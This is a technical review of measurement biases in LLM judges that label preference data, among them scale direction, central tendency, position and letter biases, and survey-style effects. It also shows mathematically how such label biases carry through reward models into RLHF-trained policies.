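| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.25 |

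Gemma and GPT-5.4 had the highest flip agreement of the seven models, with almost equal scores, but their disagreements had different causes. Gemma hardly ever changed its score on repetition, so reversing the scale accounts for most of its disagreement (0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169). GPT-5.4 changed about 14% of its scores without any reversal, and the reversal added only about 4 percentage points. A developer who averaged several runs on the ordinary scale would therefore reduce GPT-5.4's random variation but not Gemma's dependence on the direction of the scale.

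Kim and colleagues repeated the test with seven judges on five benchmarks. The difference was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 0.02, their threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. It was generally smallest on JudgeBench, the set with objectively correct answers. On the news summaries, for six of the seven judges, the reversal had the least effect on scores for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and the most effect on scores for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when a judge has something external to check. Safety scores on another benchmark were among the most affected, despite fairly explicit criteria.

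The difference also includes any extra inconsistency that an unfamiliar scale causes. On a subset of the summaries, GPT-4o-mini's repeat agreement was 90.2% with the ordinary scale and 86.6% with the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline lowered the difference from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so the extra inconsistency explains little of it.

### Averaging the two directions

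To correct for this, Kim and colleagues score each response once in each direction and average the ordinary score with the converted one. They tested this on three benchmarks of paired responses, with the judge scoring each response separately. Compared with a single score on the ordinary scale, averaging raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark and lowered it in two. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

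However, averaging two scores helps for reasons unrelated to direction. It reduces random variation and allows half-points, which break some ties. A fair test therefore has to compare the average of two scores from opposite directions with the average of two scores from the same direction.

Kim and colleagues ran this comparison for four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. On RewardBench, averaging one ordinary and one reversed score from Gemma was 2.8 points more accurate than averaging two ordinary scores, but only 0.2 points more accurate than averaging two reversed ones, so most of the gain seems to come from using the reversed scale. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 judge-benchmark combinations. A developer making two calls therefore has little reason to expect more accurate labels from reversing the scale in only one of them, although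 doing so avoids having to choose a direction.

A simple model helps explain why. Suppose a judge has a favourite number n, and its score is a weighted average of that number and the level q that it would choose from the descriptions alone. If the favourite number has weight w, the score on an ordinary five-point scale is

(1 − w)q + wn,

and the converted score from the reversed scale is

(1 − w)q + w(6 − n).

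Their average is (1 − w)q + 3w, which doesn't depend on the favourite number but is still closer to 3 than it should be. With w = 0.2 and n = 4, a response that should score 5 gets 4.8 in one direction and 4.4 in the other, which average to 4.6. One that should score 3 gets 3.2 and 2.8, which average to 3. The gap between the two responses is 1.6 in either direction and in the average, and the same response scores higher each time. Averaging would therefore correct the scores more than the preferences derived from them.

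### Letters and Roman numerals

A model's scores can also change when the scale uses different symbols for the same levels of quality. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. On a benchmark of 2,780 responses, letters changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and Roman numerals changed 17%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, letters changed 31% and Roman numerals 33%. Keeping the ordinary numbers but listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's.

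Li and colleagues did not measure how many scores change when the same prompt is sent twice. On the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that repetition alone changed 3% of scores for Gemma-4-31B and 19% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the changes that Li and colleagues report are therefore probably random, but estimating how many would require a repeat run for each judge.

Many of the changes also did little harm. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.567 when the scale used ordinary numbers, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Li and colleagues recommend trying letters, Roman numerals or a descending list, but the best choice differed between judges, and most of the differences were small. They also advise against listing the score descriptions in random order, although GPT-4o's highest correlation on this benchmark, 0.595, came from a random order.

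### Scores that bunch together

Survey researchers call a pull towards the middle of a scale *central tendency*. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found it when models scored drawings of clock faces, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0, for a drawing not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The set of 597 drawings had about 100 at each level.

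GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it often avoided the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved 5. Any imperfect rater would do some of this, because a mistake about a drawing at either end of the scale can only move its score toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues found that 34.0% of GPT-5's scores were too close to the middle, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on human scores. Part of this gap arose because the trained model made fewer mistakes overall.

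The evidence that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores is stronger at the bottom of the scale than at the top. It gave a 0 to about 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell many of these drawings apart but gave too few 0s. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as avoidance of the top score, but a model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would produce the same pattern.

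They also tested whether medical language made the models cautious. When they removed the clinical terms and presented the task as a judgment of image quality, GPT-5's average error grew from 0.67 to 0.82 points, and it recognised only 5% of the best drawings instead of 22%. The clinical terms apparently gave it useful information about what to look for.

Language models that judge written responses may cluster their scores away from the middle of the scale. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the responses, while GPT-4o tended to give 4 out of 5. For preference labels, the ties this clustering creates matter more than where the scores cluster.

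A longer scale does not necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Averaging repeated scores reduces ties. When GPT-5.4 scored four responses from 1 to 10 in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, the tie rate fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight.

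### Scoring each response or choosing between them

Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge both responses and ask which is better. If both formats measured the same thing, the response with the higher score would also win the direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with people and with GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. The raters scored each response on its own, from 1 to 7, and also compared responses in pairs. The researchers showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

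| Result of the two formats | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |
| Tie in one format only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Tie in both | 27.7% | 13.3% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. When both formats named a winner, they named opposite ones in 38% of cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Unrelated choices would conflict half the time, so the formats agreed only modestly more often than chance on these pairs. The responses all came from the same small model, and pairs with conflicting results tended to be closer in quality.

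Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Thirty-three computer science students evaluated pairs of responses to 720 prompts, and the same students used both formats on the same items at different times. Two students chose the same result, including "no preference", for 59% of response pairs when comparing directly and 54% when the researchers derived preferences from their ratings. Weighted kappa, which counts opposite preferences as a larger disagreement than a preference and a tie, was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings, so neither format had a clear advantage.

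A student's own ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 60% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. That is possible, but it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the change of format, because the students never repeated one. Kim and colleagues' repeat runs showed how often judges contradicted themselves within the same format, and there is no such figure for the students.

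Newer models match people slightly better when they compare items than when they score them directly. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash evaluated almost 4,900 news items both ways. Comparisons matched the human order of a pair up to 4.2 percentage points more often than scores from 1 to 7 did, depending on the type of rating, though in one case Gemini gained almost nothing. Direct scores can also work well. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, Qwen-2.5-72B's direct scores had a correlation of 0.91 with a Bradley-Terry scale built from human comparisons, compared with 0.85 for direct scores from human experts.

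Direct comparison has a larger advantage over scoring when scores tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes 3,662 pairs to which GPT-5 had given equal scores, although one response was better according to a reference judgment. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare them directly, with a tie still allowed, it chose one response in 97.9% of cases and was accurate 78.5% of the time.

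But those pairs all had a winner according to the reference. When two responses don't really differ in quality, a judge may still pick a winner. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* gave the responses in each pair nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale. But both picked winners in direct comparisons, and many of their picks changed when the researchers repeated the question. A developer who replaces scores with comparisons to avoid ties may recover some real preferences but also add some arbitrary ones.

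Comparison can also expose preferences for irrelevant features. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes a test in which judges evaluated recorded speech with and without added silence. One judge, UniSRM, gave 84–86% of the recordings the same score with and without the silence. But when it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the padded one only 6.9% of the time, counting ties as half. Whole-number scores were too coarse to reveal this preference. This may help explain why Tripathi and colleagues found that distracting features changed many more verdicts in direct comparisons than in separate scores. A coarse scale hides small biases as well as small differences in quality, and a direct comparison can turn either into a label.

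### Fixed examples that reveal how a rater uses the scale

Two raters can give the same score and mean different things by it. Gary King and colleagues (2004) addressed this problem in surveys with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. The method is unrelated to anchoring bias, in which an earlier number influences a later answer. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more, even though Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to fictional people with little influence. When King and colleagues compared each self-rating with the same person's vignette ratings, the Mexican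 respondents ranked higher.

The method requires people to use the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes, and to understand each vignette as other respondents do. A developer could apply it to judges by having each one score a few fixed responses. Suppose judge X gives a weak fixed response 6 out of 10 and a strong one 9, while judge Y gives them 3 and 7. If X scores response A as 7 and Y scores response B as 7, the raw scores tie. But A falls between the two fixed responses, while B equals the strong one, so B should win.

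This adjustment helps much less when one judge scores both responses. If A has the higher score, comparing both scores with the judge's scores for the fixed responses can create a tie by placing A and B in the same interval, but it can never put B ahead. Vignettes would therefore be most useful when a dataset combines scores from several judges, or when a developer changes the judge or its prompt partway through.

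*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested whether GPT-5.4 judges responses more accurately after seeing a scored example. Before GPT-5.4 scored the four responses to a prompt, the researchers showed it a response to another prompt and the score it had given that response. It identified the best of the four in 71.7% of cases without an example, 72.4% with a good response as the example, 73.8% with a bad one, and 72.8% with one of each. An example from a different subject also gave 72.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers averaged eight scores per response, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and between 81.0% and 81.7% with one.

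This experiment only partly tested anchoring vignettes. King and colleagues used a respondent's ratings of the vignettes to interpret their other answers, while this experiment put the example's score in the prompt to influence the judge. That score came from the same model, so the example added no outside information about the scale. The results suggest that averaging eight scores made the example redundant, as we would expect if it mainly made single scores less erratic.

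A judge can learn more from examples with human scores. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty scored clock drawings, five for each score, before it rated a new one. Its average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. It gave a 5 to 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%, but gave a 0 to only 41% of the worst, up from 35%, so the examples reduced the bunching but did not remove it.

A scored example in the prompt can also bias a judge. Li and colleagues began their research after adding an example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial adviser, which shifted its scores for unrelated responses. They then attached a reference answer with a stated score to each question. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the new response a similar score. Reference answers marked 5 distorted the distribution of scores less and produced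 some of the highest correlations with human scores. They still changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, so a developer who adds such an answer partway through a labelling run should not compare the new scores with the old ones.

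## Are these the same biases that people show?

When a survey experiment changes a judge's answers, it shows how much the form of the question affects that judge's answers. It is a stronger claim that the judge has the human bias the experiment is meant to detect, because that means the judge errs in the same direction as people and under the same conditions. For example, if swapping two responses reverses a verdict, their order affected the verdict, whether or not people would have made the same mistake.

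Developers need only the weaker claim to correct a bias that someone has already measured. They need the stronger claim to predict a bias they haven't measured, or to use a remedy that works by making people less tired or less self-conscious.

### Five survey biases and a test with typing errors

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested the stronger claim that models show the same biases as people. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and wrote second versions that should shift people's answers in a known direction. They tested five effects, including acquiescence, response order and the difference between forbidding and not allowing. The fourth was *opinion floating*, in which people without a view move from the middle option to "don't know" when a question offers both. The fifth was the *odd/even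 scale effect*, in which people mostly move to the options beside the middle one, rather than to the extremes, when the middle option is removed.

The researchers also made control versions containing typing errors, such as scrambled letters, which don't normally change people's answers. They gave nine models a total of 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each version. Three were Llama 2 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and three were Llama 2 chat models, which had further training on instructions and human preferences. The others were two GPT-3.5 models and Solar, a version of Llama 2 trained on instructions.

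| Effect | Shifted as people do | Shifted the opposite way | No significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 6 models | 1 | 2 |
| Response order | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Odd/even scale | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Opinion floating | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Forbid/allow | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The models' biases somewhat resembled people's, going in the same direction in 22 of the 45 combinations and in the opposite direction in nine. But no model matched people on all five effects, and the human bias would have been a poor predictor of a given model's bias.

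Even the matches with human biases are hard to interpret, because the typing errors also significantly changed some answers from every model. Wording that invited agreement moved GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.5 percentage points towards the suggested answer, which looks like acquiescence, but typing errors in the original questions moved it 12 to 29 points away from that answer. The chat models were generally less sensitive than the base models to the biased wordings and more sensitive to the typing errors.

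People with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues did not find this pattern consistently in the models they tested. The more recent judges tested by Huang and by Brocai and Becker look more human in this respect, because their answers changed most on close decisions. But any bias of fixed size would change close decisions most, so the similarity is weak evidence of a shared psychology.

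The study compared models with published findings about people rather than giving people the same questions. All nine models are also very old now, but newer ones still do not consistently show the human pattern. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models preferred the last option in a written list, whereas people favour early ones, and the direction of the yes/no biases that Huang found varied between models.

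### A preference for the letter A

A model's answers can shift in the same direction as people's for a different reason. A model that often picks the first option may be responding to its position in the list or to its label, which is usually "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by moving the label "A" to other positions, and the models still chose it too often. People who favor early options are responding to position, so the models resembled them partly because the first option happened to be labelled "A".

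They measured this *A-bias* as the probability of choosing "A", averaged over different assignments of answers to letters, minus 1/k, the probability expected by chance with k options. A model that chooses "A" 40% of the time among four options has an A-bias of 15 percentage points. Models with further training on instructions or human preferences had about as much A-bias as base models.

Correcting the answers by averaging over orders did not make them resemble people's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census results, but its corrected answers to 19 of the 25 questions were still nearer to an even split than to the census.

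A preference judge that chooses between "Response A" and "Response B" could be biased by both position and letter. If a developer swaps the two texts and leaves the labels in place, each response gets each position and each letter once. Averaging the two results then balances both biases, and the developer doesn't need to know which one affected the judge.

### Answers that make a good impression

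Survey respondents also change their answers to look good, which is called *social desirability bias*. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 times the standard deviation of human scores. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

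Of all the biases tested in this period, social desirability bias looks most like its human counterpart, since people also present themselves more favourably when they know they are being assessed. GPT-4 could usually recognise a personality test from five items, and telling it that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items together. Wording every item in reverse cut the bias by about half, so acquiescence can't explain all of it.

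*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters and answered a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly improved scores on all five traits for all nine models, a total of 45 results. When the models instead chose which of two equally desirable statements better described the character, only 4 of the 45 results still shifted significantly. The paired answers reflected the characters' intended personalities somewhat less accurately, although this format also collected half as many answers.

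The models were told to look good, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would do so unprompted. A preference judge also compares responses rather than describing itself, so the nearest equivalent bias would be to favour whichever response sounds more considerate or principled, even if it is less accurate. Pairwise comparison alone would not prevent this. Okada and colleagues matched the statements in each pair for desirability, but a developer can't expect two responses from a policy to be matched that way.

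Survey researchers also try to reduce social desirability bias by hiding the purpose of the question. They describe people who differ in several ways at once and ask for a practical judgment about each, so that respondents are less aware that the study concerns prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eleven small and medium-sized open-weight models in four such experiments. In one, respondents acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property, on a five-point scale.

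German respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise similar men. Four of the six instruction-tuned models rated them 0.05 to 0.15 points higher, and the other two showed almost no difference. But all eleven models leaned towards stereotypes overall on a separate set of questions that gave too little information for an answer, so the ratings alone don't show that the models favoured trans applicants or had no prejudice.

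Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable behaviour learned in post-training, the training that follows text prediction. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model fits this explanation, since its base version rated trans women 0.18 points lower and its tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. Mistral does not fit it, since its base version already rated them 0.17 points higher. The researchers did not train any models to test their explanation. Whatever the cause, a disguise that makes people more candid did not have that effect on these models. A developer who used it to check a judge for prejudice could wrongly conclude that the judge had none.

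### Do models take shortcuts?

Satisficing could explain several survey biases at once, including acquiescence and order effects. Li (2025) argues in *Old Experience Helps* that language models satisfice too. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a hypothesis, a technical advance or a finding. Li then reordered the options, moved the labels, or asked what the main contribution was not. These changes altered 10.5–25.4% of the smallest model's answers and, on average, just over 5% of the largest model's. Answers changed most for papers in the rarest category.

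This resembles satisficing, which is more common among less able respondents and on harder questions. But a bias of fixed size would produce the same pattern. Li limited each answer to a single token, so the models could not work longer on a difficult paper. A test of satisficing has to vary the amount of effort.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant change, such as a number that might act as an anchor. The bias score was

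s = k × (average answer to the changed version − average answer to the neutral version) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If the change moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, in the direction it moves people, the score is 0.2.

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Four of the other biases went the opposite way in all seven models, although with five decisions per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Across four model families, reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. The average size of their bias was 0.031 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in any model.

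Reasoning effort varied less than planned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 reasoning tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested for it, though the result just missed statistical significance. If it holds up, the content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length.

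Reasoning seems more useful when a model compares responses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the small Qwen 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders of the responses 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. On pairs that tested reasoning ability, consistency rose from 76% to 96% and accuracy from 77% to 96%. On ordinary chat responses, where accuracy was already 95%, consistency did not change.

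These results could occur even if position bias stayed the same. Suppose coming first adds 0.5 to a response's score in the Bradley-Terry model. If reasoning increases the better response's perceived lead from one unit to three, swapping the order changes its chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 20. This would explain why reasoning helps most when it reveals which answer is right. It may do little on matters of taste, and it can even increase the bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models made economic choices, and written reasoning increased the estimated position bias in three of them. In the fourth, it reversed the direction of the bias and made it larger.

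*Tampered ML* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that order effects come from laziness. Judges compared an original research design with a version containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the clearest position biases, choosing the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. But when it was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was seldom just guessing. Several models also reasoned longer and were less confident when the original came second.

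### Token frequency, architecture and training

One explanation that applies only to language models is that they give common tokens a higher probability whatever the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reviews older evidence for this and finds that current models, including reasoning models, can still lean heavily towards one answer. Token frequency could explain A-bias, and also why Bhatt and Ivanova could reduce yes/no bias by subtracting each answer's usual log-probability. It less convincingly explains GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict, which persisted when Huang replaced the letters with numerals and other symbols.

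Another possible cause is the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Most of these models use *causal masking*, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A model can therefore use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking favours early tokens more strongly as a network gets deeper, while common methods of encoding position favour nearby tokens. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026), the combination often gives the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle.

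These opposing forces might explain why some judges favour the first response and others the last. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, favoured the first text when judging reading difficulty and the second when judging essays. The theories also describe how much influence a token has, which doesn't determine which response wins, because a judge that pays more attention to one response may notice more of its faults.

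Training also affects these biases, but researchers disagree about which stage matters most. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models on their own and each other's instruction data, and measured 32 biases in every combination, using three random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

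Later training can still change the size and even the direction of a bias, although pretraining explains more of the overall pattern. Before instruction training, T5, one of the study's two models, had almost no tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion was believable (scored at −0.03), but afterward it had a strong one (0.50). The other model, OLMo, went from 0.04 to −0.32 on the same measure. Itzhak and colleagues did not study training on preferences, which is where Tjuatja's chat models differed from their base versions.

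### One judge, asked many times

For correcting labels, the practical differences between a judge and a respondent matter more than the cause of the bias. A judge doesn't get tired between separate calls, so it treats the last pair in a long run as it would have treated the first, but its answers do depend on what else is in the same prompt. Survey designers shorten questionnaires to keep people attentive. The personality scores suggest that developers may also benefit from asking fewer questions at once, because each prompt then contains less that could influence an answer.

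Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could give a model the same question with its answers in up to 5,000 different orders, which no respondent would tolerate. Even two versions make an experiment much more precise. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no question, 500 in each version, and about half say "yes". The standard error of the difference between the versions is

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 3.2 percentage points.

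Now suppose a judge labels 500 pairs in both versions, which also takes 1,000 answers. It changes its verdict on 10% of the pairs, 8% in one direction and 2% in the other. The difference is 6 points, with a standard error of

√((0.10 − 0.06²)/500) = 1.4 percentage points.

A survey would need about 5,200 respondents to be as precise. The developer also learns which labels changed, whereas a split-ballot experiment shows only the average effect.

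Using a single judge is a disadvantage because its errors repeat. Suppose that annotators favour longer responses by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. If 100 annotators share the work equally, the bias in the dataset will usually be between 0 and 4 points. A single judge with a bias of 12 points will give the dataset that same bias, even if it produces a million labels.

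Weeber and colleagues accounted for this repetition in their statistics by grouping the 200 answers a model gave to each description, instead of treating them as independent opinions. Adding other judges can help, but if biases in judging depend on pretraining, as they did in Itzhak's study, two judges built on the same pretrained model will add less variety than two from different families.

### Which remedies need a human respondent?

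Some survey remedies work by changing how people think or feel, while others only balance an irrelevant feature of the question.

| Survey remedy | Why it works with people | What happens with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders | Each option gets each position | Works whichever position the judge favours |
| Reverse the question | Agreement counts once for each side | Works if the judge understands the reversal |
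| Pair equally desirable options | Neither choice looks better | Works if the developer can match the options |
| Hide the purpose in a scenario | People become less guarded | Failed with instruction-tuned models |
| Encourage more thought | People take fewer shortcuts | Helps on some tasks and not on others |
| Shorten the questionnaire | People get less tired | Irrelevant between calls, but can matter within a prompt |

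A developer can correct for position bias by asking in both orders, without knowing why the judge prefers a position. This assumes only that the order is irrelevant to the right answer and that its effect is similar for both responses. A remedy that assumes the judge's bias runs in the same direction as people's is riskier. Suppose a developer knows that human readers favour early options and always puts the new policy's response second to avoid giving it an unfair advantage. If the judge favours the last option, this order gives the new policy an unfair advantage.

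When a developer measures a bias and a change of wording shifts 8% of verdicts, some of that shift may be the judge's response to any change at all. The developer can check by repeating the original prompt and by making a change that should have no effect, such as the typing errors Tjuatja and colleagues used. If a few misspellings also shift 8% of verdicts, the judge is sensitive to small changes in general, and there is little reason to name the problem after a human bias.

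## Which label biases reach the trained policy?

Training weakens or removes some of the biases in a judge's labels and passes others on to the policy. Two extra terms in the Bradley-Terry formula help to tell them apart:

P(A chosen) = σ(Δ + γs + δΔφ).

Here Δ is the true gap in quality between A and B. The second term is position bias, where γ is the advantage of coming first, and s is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The third term is feature bias, where φ measures an irrelevant feature of a response, such as its length. Δφ is the difference in φ between A and B, and δ is how strongly the judge favours the feature.

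A reward model's input includes the prompt and the response, but not the response's position when the judge compared the pair. The model can learn to reward length because length is visible in the text, but it can learn to reward first position only if the responses that came first also had something else in common.

### Random order weakens the labels

Suppose A is better by one unit (Δ = 1), and the judge has a strong position bias (γ = 1) but no feature bias. The judge picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.88 when A comes first and σ(0) = 0.50 when A comes second. If the order is random, A wins 69% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge. A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of 0.80 instead of 1, because σ(0.80) = 0.69.

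Under this formula, the better response, here A, always gets the higher reward, however large γ is, but the reward gap can become very small. With γ = 3, the gap between responses of slightly different quality shrinks by about 82%. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders reduces noise but still gives 0.69, so it doesn't restore the full gap. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), restores it, because they are 2 in one order and 0 in the other, which average to the true gap of 1.

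When the gaps shrink, the policy improves less, because it gains less reward for improving while the penalty for drifting from its starting model stays the same. If a judge had a strong position bias on essays and none on code, the policy would learn less about essays, but it would not learn to favour a particular kind of essay.

### Shifts that cancel, and where they stop cancelling

A change in the rubric may raise or lower a judge's scores for every response to a prompt by the same amount. This shift cancels when a developer compares the scores of two responses to that prompt, even if its size differs between prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model's training depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect.

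The shift also cancels in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Adding 0.5 to every reward also raises the average by 0.5, so the differences stay the same.

A pass mark can prevent a uniform shift in scores from cancelling when two responses are compared. Suppose the responses deserve 4.2 and 3.7 and the pass mark is 4, so only the first passes. If harsher wording lowers both scores by 0.3, both responses fail and the preference becomes a tie. The end of a scale can have the same effect. On a scale that stops at 5, raising scores of 4.4 and 4.9 by 0.6 makes both of them 5. When every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group about which response was better.

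Some developers replace pass/fail verdicts with the judge's probability that a response meets each criterion, which should allow finer distinctions. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when the judge is confident, it assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the scores end up much like pass/fail verdicts.

### Why feature bias grows during training

Feature bias, unlike position bias, remains when the order of the responses is randomised. Suppose response A is worse than B (Δ = −0.3) but one unit longer, and the judge's length bias adds δ = 0.5 per unit. The judge then chooses A with probability σ(−0.3 + 0.5) = σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, so the reward model learns to score A 0.2 higher than B even though A is worse.

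Training can then turn a small error in reward into a large change in behaviour. If training maximises the reward minus β times a standard measure of drift from the starting model, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the starting model. A small β means a weak penalty, so rewards have more influence. Comparing two responses shows how their odds change:

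π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

With β = 0.1, an unearned reward of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by e¹, or about 2.7. If two equally good responses were equally likely before training, the one with the unearned reward would become 73% likely and the other 27%. An unearned reward of 0.3 would multiply the odds by about 20.

Such a bias would be hard to find in the labels. When two responses are equally good, an advantage of 0.1 raises the chance that the judge picks the favored one from 50% to only 52.5%. A developer would need about 3,100 pairs of equally good responses that differ in the feature to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

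The change in behaviour also depends on how common the feature was before training. If 20% of the starting model's responses have it, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the share to 40%, but if 1% have it, the share rises to 2.7%. These figures assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real training usually stops short of it, and reward models make other mistakes, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

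### How a form bias becomes a feature bias

A developer can accidentally lose the protection of random order, for example by using a script that lists responses alphabetically by model name. Position is then correlated with every difference between the two models' writing.

Suppose models M and N write equally good responses, and the judge has γ = 1. The reward model would learn the following unearned gaps:

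| Share of pairs with M first | Share won by M | Learned advantage for M |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |

The reward model's input includes neither the order nor the names of the models, so it learns to associate the advantage with M's habits, such as using more headings or longer sentences. The policy then learns those habits. Even a 60:40 split gives an unearned reward of 0.19, which multiplies the odds by about 6 when β = 0.1.

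Position bias can also favour a feature when the order is random, if some responses benefit more than others from coming first. Let the advantage of first position be γ_A for A and γ_B for B. The log-odds of choosing A are Δ + γ_A when A comes first and Δ − γ_B when it comes second, which average to

Δ + (γ_A − γ_B) / 2.

If coming first adds 1.0 to a long response's score but only 0.4 to a short one's, averaging over both orders still leaves the long response with a 0.3 advantage. Similarly, a bias towards answering "yes" that is strongest on borderline criteria favours vague responses.

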